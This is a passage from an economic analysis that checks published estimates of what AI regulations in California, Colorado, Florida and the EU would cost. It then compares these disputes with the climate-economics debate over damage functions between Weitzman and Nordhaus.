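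Rinehart next replaces wages with outside contractors' rates, because he argues that many small firms will have to hire help. He uses $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for engineers who build web pages, both from a website that collects contract rates from its users. The first is 2.6 times the official rate for risk assessments, and the second is 4.3 times the official rate for automated decisions. With full coverage and these rates, the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules rises from $835 million to $6.2 billion. Rinehart writes that every estimate in the assessment assumes in-house work. That is true of the two AI parts, but Behnke and colleagues did use outside auditors' rates for the cybersecurity audits, about $150 an hour for firms with revenue between $100 million and $1 billion and $290 for larger ones. Some mixture of wages and contract rates is probably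 right for the AI duties as well. Applying $395 an hour to every firm, including large ones with their own developers, is hard to defend.

Rinehart's ten-year totals contain what looks like an arithmetical error. He estimates that the automated-decision rules would cost $18 billion to $28 billion under the official assumptions, discounted at 2% a year. The inputs he quotes are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, which come to $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion at the same discount rate. Discounting can't explain the gap, since the upper figure is only $3.1 billion without it. Even if every year cost as much as the first, the undiscounted total would be $8.3 billion.

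The same gap appears in each of his other scenarios. The figures in the right-hand column below use his quoted hours, rates and firm counts, with costs in each of the nine later years set at 15% to 30% of the first year's and discounted at 2%. For automated decisions, they use 300 hours, the middle of the official range.

| Ten-year cost | Printed by Rinehart | From his inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official assumptions | $4 billion to $7 billion | $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion |
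| Risk assessments, every firm covered | $8 billion to $12 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion |
| Risk assessments, every firm, contractor rates | up to $32 billion | up to $3.2 billion |
| Automated decisions, official assumptions | $18 billion to $28 billion | $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion |
| Automated decisions, every firm covered | $31 billion to $49 billion | $3.2 billion to $4.9 billion |
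| Automated decisions, every firm, contractor rates | up to $210 billion | up to $21 billion |

The printed figures are all about ten times too high, probably because of a single misplaced decimal point. Rinehart's preferred estimate, which assumes that every firm is covered and uses official wages, should be about $4 billion to $6 billion for the two provisions together, not $39 billion to $61 billion. Comparisons between his scenarios still hold because the error affects them all alike.

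Rinehart's third change is to the hours, which he estimated by asking three chatbots to act as a compliance officer. For risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year and 150 to 240 in each later year, compared with official figures of 120 and 18 to 36. ChatGPT gave 90 to 250 hours and then 40 to 150. For automated decisions, ChatGPT's first-year range of 80 to 300 hours was mostly below the official one, while Claude's and Grok's ranges reached 640 and 730 hours. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" but concludes that the official ones are probably too low.

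The chatbots' estimates of hours are also assumed parameters, since nobody has compared them with time sheets. They may also include more work than the official 120 hours, which covers only what the rule adds to existing law. A chatbot playing a compliance officer may well count the entire risk assessment, which Behnke and colleagues agree would take far longer. Rinehart reports that Claude's and Grok's hours make risk assessments ten times as expensive as the official estimate, but his chatbot figures assume that every firm is covered and the official one does not. When both assume that every firm is covered, the ratio is about six.

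The most useful difference between the chatbots' estimates and the assessment's is in their figures for later years. Even at Claude's and Grok's lowest figures, three-quarters of the ten-year cost of risk assessments falls after the first year. A survey of what firms spend on updating these documents would therefore improve the estimate more than further argument about the initial 120 hours.

### The €31 billion figure for the EU AI Act

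The best-known European dispute over a compliance estimate is also about coverage. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the European Union's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It multiplied AI spending by the percentage that compliance would add to it, 17%, instead of using hours and wages. That overhead rate came from a study for the European Commission by a group that included CEPS, a research institute in Brussels.

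CEPS replied that the Center had applied the rate to far more spending than it was meant for. The 17% is for high-risk systems, which carry the Act's heaviest duties, and only a firm that does none of the required work already would pay all of it. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If those systems account for the same share of spending, the Center's calculation gives €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion instead of €31 billion. The cost would be lower still to the extent that developers already test and document their systems, and higher if more systems are high-risk than the Commission expected.

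Later estimates for Europe are hard to compare with this one. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act and to data and cybersecurity laws, and forecast that it would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, so it does not isolate the cost of the AI Act.

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for the think tank to which the Center for Data Innovation belongs, gives no total. Nagrath argues that most of the compliance cost falls on American firms, because they supply most of the general-purpose models and many of the high-risk systems used in Europe. Whether to include that cost depends on whose economy the analyst is studying. Behnke and colleagues left out firms with no physical presence in California, although the state's privacy law applies to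 many of them, because state guidance concerns effects on California businesses.

Nagrath also counts fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue for the most serious violations. For Microsoft, with revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, the maximum would be about $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it was then earning from AI. But a firm that complies fully pays no fine, so adding the maximum fine to the cost of full compliance overstates the firm's costs. An estimate that includes fines should multiply them by the chance of a violation. Even then, fines are a transfer from firms to the government, so they count as a cost to firms but not to the economy as a whole.

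### How earlier forecasts turned out

Evidence from other fields suggests that forecasts of total compliance cost are more often too high than too low. In 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts for 28 regulations, many of them environmental or workplace-safety rules, with later assessments of what the rules had cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of them and too low for only three.

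Forecasts of the total cost of the federal environmental and workplace rules were too high mainly because forecasters overestimated how much the rules would change, either because they got the baseline wrong or because some firms did not comply. Their forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate, and the errors went in both directions about equally. In the hours-wages-firms formula, overestimating the change is closest to overestimating the number of firms doing new work. The forecast benefits were probably too high as well, so an analyst who lowers the estimated cost of an AI rule for this reason has to lower the estimated benefit too.

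Forecasts of paperwork are even less reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review covered 200 official estimates of the hours that forms and reports would take. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. In 76 cases, the agency that made the estimate had not converted the hours into money.

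One of the few federal estimates for AI has the same weakness. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, but gave no dollar figure. The department expected up to 15 companies to report, but did not know the actual number. The average would be 333 hours per company if 15 reported, and 1,000 if only five did. Trade groups replied that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a payments company told a trade publication that each company's cost could be $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $100 an hour, even the lower figure would pay for 5,700 hours, more than the department estimated for the whole industry.

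These disagreements persist partly because regulators rarely go back to collect the actual hours. The estimates also often come from firms that oppose a rule and gain from a high number, or from agencies that propose it and gain from a low one. California's automated-decision duties start on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations*. Within a year or so of that date, a modest survey could measure how many firms had to send the notices and how long the work took, and its results could replace the estimates of 5,233 firms and 240 to 360 hours.

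## Turning a rule into a shock to the whole economy

Hours and wages measure what a firm spends to comply with a rule. They don't include the output the economy loses when a firm drops a useful tool, delays a product or loses customers to a rival in another state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described this lost output in a 2025 paper as the opportunity cost of regulating AI. To estimate it, an analyst has to choose a shock and enter it in a model, or take some share of a growth forecast.

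Four American estimates from 2025 show how much depends on that choice. They cover jobs in Colorado, GDP in Florida, national GDP and jobs, and federal tax revenue. In each, one input that nobody has measured accounts for most of the result.

### Five shocks to Colorado

Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) ran the REMI model with several shocks in *Unintended Costs*, the Common Sense Institute's report on Colorado's 2024 AI law. The largest estimated job loss was more than 100 times the smallest.

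| Shock entered in the model | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital 17% lower | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital 39.6% lower | 764 | $143 million |
| Personnel compliance costing $99.4 million | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Technology sector's contribution to growth 40% lower | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs 1% higher in six sectors | about 40,000 | over $4 billion |

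The two smallest figures start from European evidence. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared technology start-ups in the European Union with American ones after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. They found about 17% fewer venture-capital deals in the EU and 39.6% less money raised in the average deal. Young and colleagues assume that Colorado attracts $10,426 of venture capital for every $1 million of GDP. On that assumption, GDP growth of $28 billion in 2026 would bring in another $292 million of venture capital, and a 17% cut would remove about $50 million of that.

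This calculation applies the European fall to one year's growth in venture capital, but Jia, Jin and Wagman measured a fall in total venture capital. Colorado's GDP is roughly $550 billion, so at the same ratio its total venture capital is about $5.7 billion, and 17% of that is nearly $1 billion. If the model's response stays proportional, the loss would be about 6,400 jobs instead of 328. The report also treats the two European findings as alternatives, although they describe the same fall. With 17% fewer deals and 39.6% less money in each, the total raised drops by half. If the European evidence is right, venture-capital losses would therefore be much larger than those in the table.

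The figure of 30,359 errs in the other direction. Young and colleagues reached it by cutting the technology sector's whole contribution to the state's growth by 40%. That sector produces a fifth of Colorado's GDP, while venture capital amounts to about 1%. Many established companies in the sector raise no venture capital, so a fall in start-up funding doesn't show how much the sector's output would fall. Jia, Jin and Wagman's rough estimate of the jobs lost at young ventures was between about 3,600 and 30,000 for the entire EU. The Colorado figure includes knock-on losses in other industries, but it is still remarkable that the estimate for one state exceeds the top of that range. For this scenario, the report's summary also mislabels an $8.9 billion loss of business sales as lost personal income, which the main text puts at $4.1 billion.

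The personnel figure comes closest to costing a rule by hours and wages. Firms spend about $2,810 per employee each year on human resources, and 8.4% of that goes on technology. Young and colleagues assume that the law would raise this technology spending by 5% to 10%, or $49.7 million to $99.4 million across the state. They use the higher amount and estimate a loss of 1,290 jobs in 2026 and 1,480 in 2030. They support the 10% with a finding that about 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, but what AI can do is not evidence of what firms would spend on compliance. Still, the steps are visible, so a critic can replace any of them.

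### What 1% of production costs would mean in money

The report does not give its 1% rise in production costs in dollars, but the model's other results allow a rough conversion. In the model, the $99.4 million of personnel costs leads to 1,480 lost jobs in 2030, or about 15 jobs per million dollars. At that rate, 40,000 lost jobs correspond to a cost of about $2.7 billion a year, 27 times the personnel cost.

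The California assessment put the first-year cost of the state's draft rules on risk assessments and automated decisions at a little over $1 billion. Colorado's economy is a little over an eighth the size of California's, so similar rules there would cost about $140 million. The two states' rules differ, but it is hard to see how that could explain a 19-fold difference in cost.

Young and colleagues could reply that the 1% covers more than paperwork, because they also expect the law to make firms automate less and adopt AI tools more slowly. Most of the $2.7 billion would then be productivity that AI would have added. A hospital group with yearly costs of $1 billion would have to lose $10 million a year because of the law. Its paperwork would cost far less than that, so nearly all of the loss would have to come from AI tools it gave up or postponed. Estimating that loss requires forecasts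 of how much AI would save hospitals and how much of that saving the law would block, and the report contains neither.

Young and colleagues apply the same 1% rise in costs to all six sectors, so differences between the sectors' results are not evidence about the law. They conclude that healthcare is the sector most at risk, with over 13,300 jobs lost in 2030 compared with about 1,440 in education. That ranking comes from the size of each sector and from how the model expects its customers and suppliers to respond to higher costs. They also attribute a small gain in insurers' output in 2026 to a likely surge in demand for cover from firms trying to comply. That explanation can't have come from the model, because the shock they entered was a rise in insurers' costs.

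### Why a 1% productivity loss costs more than 1% of output

*The $38 Billion Mistake*, Longe's brief for the James Madison Institute, uses a different kind of shock for its Florida estimate, a 1% loss of efficiency combined with lower productivity among workers. The brief assumes that the effect on workers would be largest for high earners but doesn't give its size. In the OG-USA model, the two assumptions lower Florida's GDP by an average of 1.94% between 2026 and 2035, or $38.1 billion a year.

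Much of the amplification from 1% to 1.94% is a standard property of growth models. OG-USA uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a common formula for how an economy turns capital and labour into output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP). The exponent α is capital's share of income, which OG-USA sets at 0.35. If A falls by 1% while K and L stay the same, output falls by 1%.

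Capital does not stay the same for long, because lower productivity makes each building and machine earn less. Firms then invest less until the return on capital is back at the level investors require. In this formula the return on capital, before wear and tear, is αY/K. It recovers only once K has fallen by the same percentage as Y. If both end up y% lower and labour does not change, then for small changes:

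y = 1 + 0.35y

Solving for y gives 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.54. A 1% loss of TFP therefore lowers long-run output by about 1.5%. The general multiplier is 1/(1 − α), which is 1.43 if α is 0.30 and 1.67 if α is 0.40. The multiplier is well established, but it is the same for a 0.1% shock and a 1% shock, so it doesn't help an analyst choose between them.

Longe's table also reports the falls in capital (1.66% on average) and employment (0.50%), so the 1.94% can be split into parts. The efficiency loss accounts for 1 point, capital for 0.35 × 1.66 = 0.58 points, and labour for 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.33 points. These add up to 1.91, which leaves almost nothing for the fall in workers' productivity. Either that fall was tiny or the employment row already includes it. Models of this type usually measure labour as hours weighted by each worker's productivity. If this one does, some of the 54,000 lost jobs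 represent people who are still working but produce less.

The speed of the loss is also questionable. Capital is already 1.37% lower in 2026, although firms normally take years to run down buildings and machinery. If capital had not changed in that first year, the GDP loss would have been about 1.4% instead of 1.9%.

Longe misreads two rows of the table, making the harm look cumulative. The brief warns of losing 54,000 jobs every year, but the table shows employment 64,100 below the baseline in 2026 and 47,500 below it in 2035. The gap shrinks, and the yearly figures can't be added together. The brief also predicts that a 1.4% yearly fall in wages would compound. The table shows wages 1.28% below the baseline in 2026 and 1.58% below it in 2035, whereas compounding would have put them more than 13% below by then.

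### How an assumption became a projection

When Young and colleagues ran Longe's 1% productivity loss through REMI, Colorado's employment rose at first. In REMI, less productive firms need more workers to produce the same output, and jobs are lost only later, as business moves to more productive states. A 1% shock can therefore reduce employment from the start if the modeller enters it as a cost, or raise it for a while if the modeller enters it as lost productivity. The phrase "a 1% loss" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which was used.

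The US Chamber of Commerce's national figures use the same borrowed 1%, which Crenshaw and Richards presented as the Common Sense Institute's own projection. Besides the 713,000 jobs, their REMI run for the whole country gave a loss of up to $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They also estimated that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs. They don't explain the 0.17%, which may be the 17% from the European study, written as the fraction 0.17 and then given a percent sign.

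The national GDP loss of $53.7 billion is surprisingly small, about 0.15% of the $36.4 trillion GDP that the Congressional Budget Office projects for 2030. Longe's estimate for Florida in the same year is a 1.92% loss, about 13 times as large in percentage terms, from what looks like nearly the same shock. A 1% loss of TFP across the US economy would reduce GDP by about $364 billion in 2030, even before firms cut investment.

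One possible explanation is that Crenshaw and Richards applied the 1% to only part of the economy. By Hulten's theorem, a 1% productivity loss in sectors that produce 15% of GDP lowers GDP by about 0.15%. The paper doesn't name any sectors, so readers can't check this.

Another possibility is that they did not model a productivity loss at all. The 713,000 lost jobs are roughly 0.45% of American employment, three times the percentage fall in GDP. Output per remaining worker would therefore rise, whereas a productivity loss should lower it. The figures look more like the result of a rise in production costs. They imply about $75,000 of lost GDP per lost job, and the Colorado cost scenario implies about $100,000, while the average American job produces over $200,000.

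If the shock was a rise in costs, competition between states explains part of the difference between the state and national results, since a cost that applies everywhere can't send business to a cheaper state. The Chamber was right to rerun the model for the national estimate rather than scale up Colorado's loss of 40,000 jobs. Colorado has a little under 2% of American jobs, so scaling up in proportion would give a national loss of more than 2 million, three times the Chamber's figure.

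### Is 1% conservative?

Longe calls the Florida assumptions conservative because AI systems are becoming widespread. Young and colleagues give three reasons for assuming a 1% burden on production costs: caution, a lack of data, and a wish to show that even a minimal burden could do significant damage. The third reason justifies running the scenario but is not evidence that the 1% figure is realistic. The lack of data is a reason to test several values, but the report uses only one for production costs.

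They have a better argument for the productivity version of the 1%, which they describe as missed growth. They point out that the International Monetary Fund, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey put AI's effect on productivity growth at between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year. Published forecasts are a fair check on the assumption, but they cover everything AI would add, and the cost of a rule is only the part it blocks. If AI adds 0.1 points a year, a rule would have to block all of that growth for ten years to cost 1%, whereas at 1.5 points a year it would have to do so for eight months.

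The assumption is harder to defend because the Florida estimate puts the whole loss in 2026. If AI's gain builds up evenly to the 1.5% that Penn Wharton forecasts, it doesn't pass 1% of GDP until 2032. A rule can't remove more of AI's benefit than exists, so a 1% loss in 2026 requires either a much higher growth forecast or economic damage unrelated to AI's gains, and Longe identifies neither.

An analyst could instead build up the shock from parts, using the same logic as Acemoglu's formula:

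TFP loss = share of GDP in the tasks the rule covers × AI's cost saving in those tasks × share of the saving that the rule forfeits

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the covered decisions about hiring, lending and treatment account for 5% of GDP, that AI would cut their cost by 15%, and that the rule prevents a fifth of this saving. The TFP loss is 0.15%, and after the multiplier of 1.54 the long-run loss of output is about 0.23%. With the same saving and lost share, the covered decisions would have to account for a third of GDP to produce a TFP loss of 1%. Economists can estimate the first two inputs from task data and experiments. The lost share is the least certain, and a survey of firms that have dropped or postponed an AI tool because of a rule would be a reasonable way to start estimating it.

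### Counting all of AI's growth as lost

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, estimated the fiscal cost of state AI laws without using a model of the economy. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion between 2026 and 2035 if Congress overrode (preempted) those laws. Extra tax revenue makes up $561 billion of this, and cheaper government contracts the other $39 billion.

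To estimate federal revenue, Wagener spreads Penn Wharton's 1.5% gain evenly over ten years and applies it to the Congressional Budget Office's GDP projections. The extra output is $47 billion in 2026, rises to $659 billion in 2035 and totals about $3.24 trillion. Federal receipts have averaged 17.3% of GDP, and applying that share to the total gives $561 billion.

The calculation attributes the entire gain to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to American output for ten years if states kept their laws. Wagener makes a weaker claim in the text, that state laws would push most of the benefits beyond the ten-year period. The calculation does not include how strict the laws are, how many firms they cover or how much they slow adoption.

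The revenue gain from preemption is proportional to the share of AI's growth that state laws would prevent. It is about $280 billion if they prevent half and $56 billion if they prevent a tenth. If the laws instead delayed all of that growth by one year, the gain would be about $97 billion.

Wagener's estimate of $39 billion in savings from cheaper contracts assumes, more modestly, that uniform rules would raise AI use among professional-services firms by 20%. He multiplies this by a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI to get a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts. If the same 20% held for the whole economy and AI's contribution rose in line with its use, state laws would lose a sixth of the gain, and the extra revenue would be about $94 billion instead of $561 billion. Even the 3% is generous, because it treats the 20% as an extra fifth of the workforce. If 40% of workers already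 use AI, a 20% increase adds only 8% of the workforce, and the saving on contracts falls from $39 billion to about $16 billion.

Wagener defends the total by noting that he used the most conservative of the leading growth forecasts. Penn Wharton's gain for 2035 is about $660 billion, compared with $2.9 trillion from McKinsey, $4.5 trillion from Goldman Sachs and $5.3 trillion from Vanguard. With Goldman's figure, even a tenth of the gain would bring in about $380 billion of revenue. His choice of forecast is cautious about growth, but it doesn't support his other input, the assumption that state laws forfeit the entire gain.

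Penn Wharton's forecast is also an odd description of a world with preemption, because Arnon based its adoption curve on technologies such as cloud computing, which spread while states were free to regulate. The forecast could just as well describe what happens if state laws remain, in which case preemption would add only the growth beyond the forecast.

The size of the forfeited share depends on how much trouble differing state laws cause. Wagener counts 1,134 AI bills and 131 enacted laws in 2025, and argues that a company may have to certify one model for California and another for New York. But many of these laws are narrow. Young and colleagues report that more than 40 states had laws on particular subjects such as deepfakes, while only four had a general framework for AI. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, published on Schneier on Security, objects that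 car makers and almost every other consumer industry already follow local rules. That shows companies can operate under a patchwork of laws, but not how much it costs them.

### How far privacy-law evidence carries over to AI rules

The GDPR findings are the only input to these estimates that measures what a rule on digital technology did to an economy. They deserve more weight than a round figure of 1%, but the GDPR differs from AI regulation in several ways that affect how an analyst can use them. Young and colleagues say little about these differences, and their methodology note even calls the GDPR an AI regulation.

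Jia, Jin and Wagman measured European deals relative to American ones. If an investor backed a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe lost a deal and the comparison group gained one, so the measured gap is larger than Europe's loss. A state government may reasonably care about such diversion, since Colorado loses when money goes to Texas. In a national estimate, Colorado's loss and Texas's gain largely cancel out.

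The study also covers the period just after the law took effect, when investors were unsure how regulators would apply it. Some of that caution probably wore off, but the Colorado estimate carries the same percentage forward to 2030, which treats an early reaction as permanent.

The rules also differ. The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, and it restricts the collection and use of data that many online businesses depend on. Colorado's 2024 law applied to AI used in a list of important decisions, and mostly required assessments, notices and appeals. The GDPR would burden a typical start-up more, but the Colorado law might have been the heavier burden for a company whose only product is software that screens job applicants. Even the direction of the adjustment therefore varies from firm to firm.

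Young and colleagues cite another GDPR study, which found that many mobile apps left the market and the number of new ones halved. This supports their argument that the fixed costs of compliance deter small entrants, which is relevant to AI because many firms that build on large models are small. But an analyst could not apply the same percentage to an AI law, because the apps depended on personal data in a way that many AI products do not.

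A 2024 working paper by Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng is more useful for choosing a shock. They compared European and American customers of a cloud-computing provider and found that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing. They calculate that firms behaved as if data had become 20% more expensive. An analyst can multiply that 20% by data's share of a firm's costs to estimate the rise in production costs. If data accounts for 1% of costs, production costs rise by 0.2%. For a 1% rise, data would have to account for 5% of costs, which is plausible for a software company but not for a hospital or a letting agency. By this measure, even the GDPR would probably not have raised costs by 1% across Colorado's six sectors.

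### Checking the forecasts and counting the benefits

The duties in Colorado's replacement law, passed in May 2026, differ too much from the original ones for anyone to test the original forecast against the new law or reuse the old estimate with a new start date. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that companies no longer need a risk-management policy, an impact assessment or an annual review of each system. The law also no longer covers legal services, one of the six sectors in the 1% scenario. Companies still have to tell people when software influences an important decision, and to offer a human review when the outcome is bad.

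The larger forecasts would have been testable if the law had survived. Colorado added 22,100 jobs in 2024, so a loss of 40,000 is nearly two years of growth at that rate, and a comparison with similar states might have revealed it. A loss of 328 jobs would have been too small to detect. The Florida figure could not be tested against any single law, because Longe estimated the effect of stringent AI rules in general, whether adopted inside or outside the state.

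The replacement law has no official estimate to check either. In October, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that the state's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost businesses, and asked it to produce one. Such an analysis would be useful if it also covered the benefits the rules are meant to produce.

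None of the four estimates includes a value for the harm that the rules would prevent. Young and colleagues expect residents to bear costs too. They come closest to describing a benefit when they discuss a study of medical implants, in which stricter liability moved innovation away from riskier products. They summarise this as giving consumers safer systems at a higher price, but their totals don't include the value of the safer systems.

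Their results show how much the law's benefits would have to be worth to offset its costs. If the 1% scenario is right, the law would have had to be worth about $670 a year to each of Colorado's roughly six million residents to make up for the GDP lost in 2030. If personnel compliance is the only cost, the figure is about $29. Judging whether the law would have been worth either amount requires knowing how often software wrongly turns people down for jobs, loans or treatment, how many of those mistakes the law would have prevented, and what each one costs the person.

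## What the climate dispute over damage functions showed

The four American estimates of AI rules put no value on harm, but climate models such as DICE do, using a damage function. Climate economists have evidence about small amounts of warming but none about large amounts. Anyone valuing a hazard that has so far appeared only in mild forms is in the same position.

### How DICE turns warming into a loss

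The latest version of Nordhaus's model, DICE-2023, uses this damage function:

Loss = 0.003467 × T²

The loss is a share of world output, and T is warming above pre-industrial temperatures in degrees Celsius. The function is quadratic, so doubling the warming quadruples the loss, for example from 3.1% at 3°C to 12.5% at 6°C.

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, estimated the loss at 3°C and fitted the curve to that single point, so the coefficient is 0.0312 divided by 3². Published studies of climate damage account for 1.6 percentage points of the loss, or about half. A study of tipping points adds 1 point, and the last 0.5 is their own judgement about effects that the studies miss, such as extreme weather and social unrest. The rest of the curve depends on the assumption that all three parts grow with the square of warming.

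Nordhaus's 2008 version gave a loss of 2.1% at 3°C. In a working-paper version of the 2024 article, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) describe the new damage coefficient as almost double that of the 2016 model. They also reran the original 1992 model and got a social cost of carbon of $18 a tonne, compared with $61 in the new model. Changes to discounting and economic growth account for some of that rise.

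Barrage and Nordhaus also ran the model with a coefficient three times as large, which gives a 9% loss at 3°C. The larger value comes from *Few and not so far between*, a statistical survey of damage estimates by Howard and Sterner (2017). The social cost of carbon under the best policy rose from $50 to $124 a tonne. The increase was less than threefold because the model responds to larger damages by cutting emissions faster, which leaves less warming to do damage. Limiting warming to 2°C passes a cost-benefit test with the larger coefficient, whereas the best policy with the standard one allows 2.6°C by 2100.

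Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their damage function is unsuitable above 4°C. Howard and Sterner's result depended greatly on how they treated the speculative estimates for warming above that level.

### Weitzman's steeper curve

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how little the evidence from mild warming restricts the rest of the curve. In Weitzman (2012), *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, he started from the 2008 version of DICE, written as the share of consumption that remains after the damage:

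Remaining share = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

He then added a steep term:

Remaining share = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The extra term is 0.008 at 3°C, where it hardly affects the result, and 0.91 at 6°C, where it dominates. Weitzman set the term's two parameters so that the curve would pass through two points of his own choosing, a loss of half of consumption at 6°C and of 99% at 12°C.

| Warming | DICE, 2008 version | DICE-2023 | Weitzman's steep curve |
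|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 12.5% | 50% |

DICE-2023 now gives a slightly larger loss at 3°C than Weitzman's curve did, but its loss at 6°C is still only a quarter of his. Fifteen years of better evidence changed the part of the damage curve that the evidence covered, but provided almost no information about the rest.

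Weitzman gave reasons for his two points but had no measurements. For 6°C, he cited a survey of 52 experts whose answers implied that about three of five major tipping points would be triggered. For 12°C, he cited a study finding that more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, heat would kill people within about six hours. He didn't claim more for his curve than for the one he criticised, and wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations.

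A small chance of extreme warming is enough to make the two curves give very different expected losses. If there is a 90% chance of 3°C of warming and a 10% chance of 6°C, the expected loss is 2.7% with the 2008 DICE curve and 7.6% with Weitzman's. Two-thirds of the expected loss with Weitzman's curve comes from the 6°C outcome.

Weitzman ran a larger test of the same kind. He assumed that greenhouse gases settle at 750 parts per million, about 2.7 times the pre-industrial level, that all the damage arrives at once in 150 years, and that the discount rate is 6%. People today would give up practically none of their consumption to avoid this under the quadratic curve, but 42% of it forever under the steep curve.

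That 42% is also sensitive to its assumptions. It becomes 75% if the damage arrives in 100 years, and 5% if the economy grows at 3% a year instead of 2%. It falls to about 1% with the preferences that Nordhaus used in 2008, which discount future welfare by 1.5% a year simply because it comes later. Nordhaus's disagreement with the Stern Review was about that discount. Weitzman concluded that his main robust finding was the lack of robustness, which applies to his own figure as much as to anyone else's.

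### The dismal theorem

Weitzman had already made a more general argument about extreme outcomes, which depends on how quickly their probability shrinks as they become more extreme. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, it shrinks very fast. A result more than three standard deviations above the average occurs 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021). In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability shrinks much more slowly.

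Evidence about ordinary outcomes can't easily distinguish a fat-tailed distribution from a thin-tailed one. Weitzman fitted several distributions to the same two probabilities for the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide: a 50% chance that it exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The chance that it exceeds 10°C is 1.4% under the fat-tailed distribution and less than one in a million under the normal distribution.

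The argument itself, which Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the dismal theorem, has four premises:

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Economists usually write this value as C^(−η), where C is consumption and η is the curvature of utility, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 2, a 99% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 10,000 times as valuable.
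2. Nothing known in advance sets a limit to the loss, so consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero.
3. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and researchers have to infer the spread from a finite number of studies.
4. What researchers believe before seeing those studies does not rule out a very wide spread.

The third and fourth premises produce the fat tail. Even if outcomes follow a normal distribution, a forecaster who must estimate its spread should use the fatter-tailed Student-t distribution, because the true spread may be wider than the data suggest. More data reduce the problem but do not remove it, because extreme events are rarely observed.

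Weitzman measures consumption on a logarithmic scale. Each equal step down that scale multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption by the same factor, while the probability of consumption falling that low shrinks by a smaller and smaller proportion. The value therefore grows faster than the probability falls, and the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should make almost any sacrifice to provide that unit.

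Weitzman put a floor under consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. If η is 2, the floor is 1% of today's consumption when that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. This makes the answer finite, but its size depends heavily on the floor, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus first disputed Weitzman's premise that the value of an extra dollar has no upper limit. In a draft paper, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's premise, they should pay however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would ruin them. If the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, the infinity disappears, and a thin-tailed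 distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

He also argued that the loss has limits. Using 400,000 years of ice-core data on temperature and carbon dioxide, he calculated that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. He pointed out that the theorem does not imply any particular policy. An unlimited expected loss is no reason to spend money on a measure that leaves the worst outcome just as likely.

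Nordhaus's remaining objection was that the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if the tail is very fat. If the probability density at low levels of consumption c shrinks in proportion to c^k, η must be at least 1 + k. He estimated exponents of roughly 2.3 to 4.5 from past collapses in output and consumption, mostly in a set of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Taking k as 3, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

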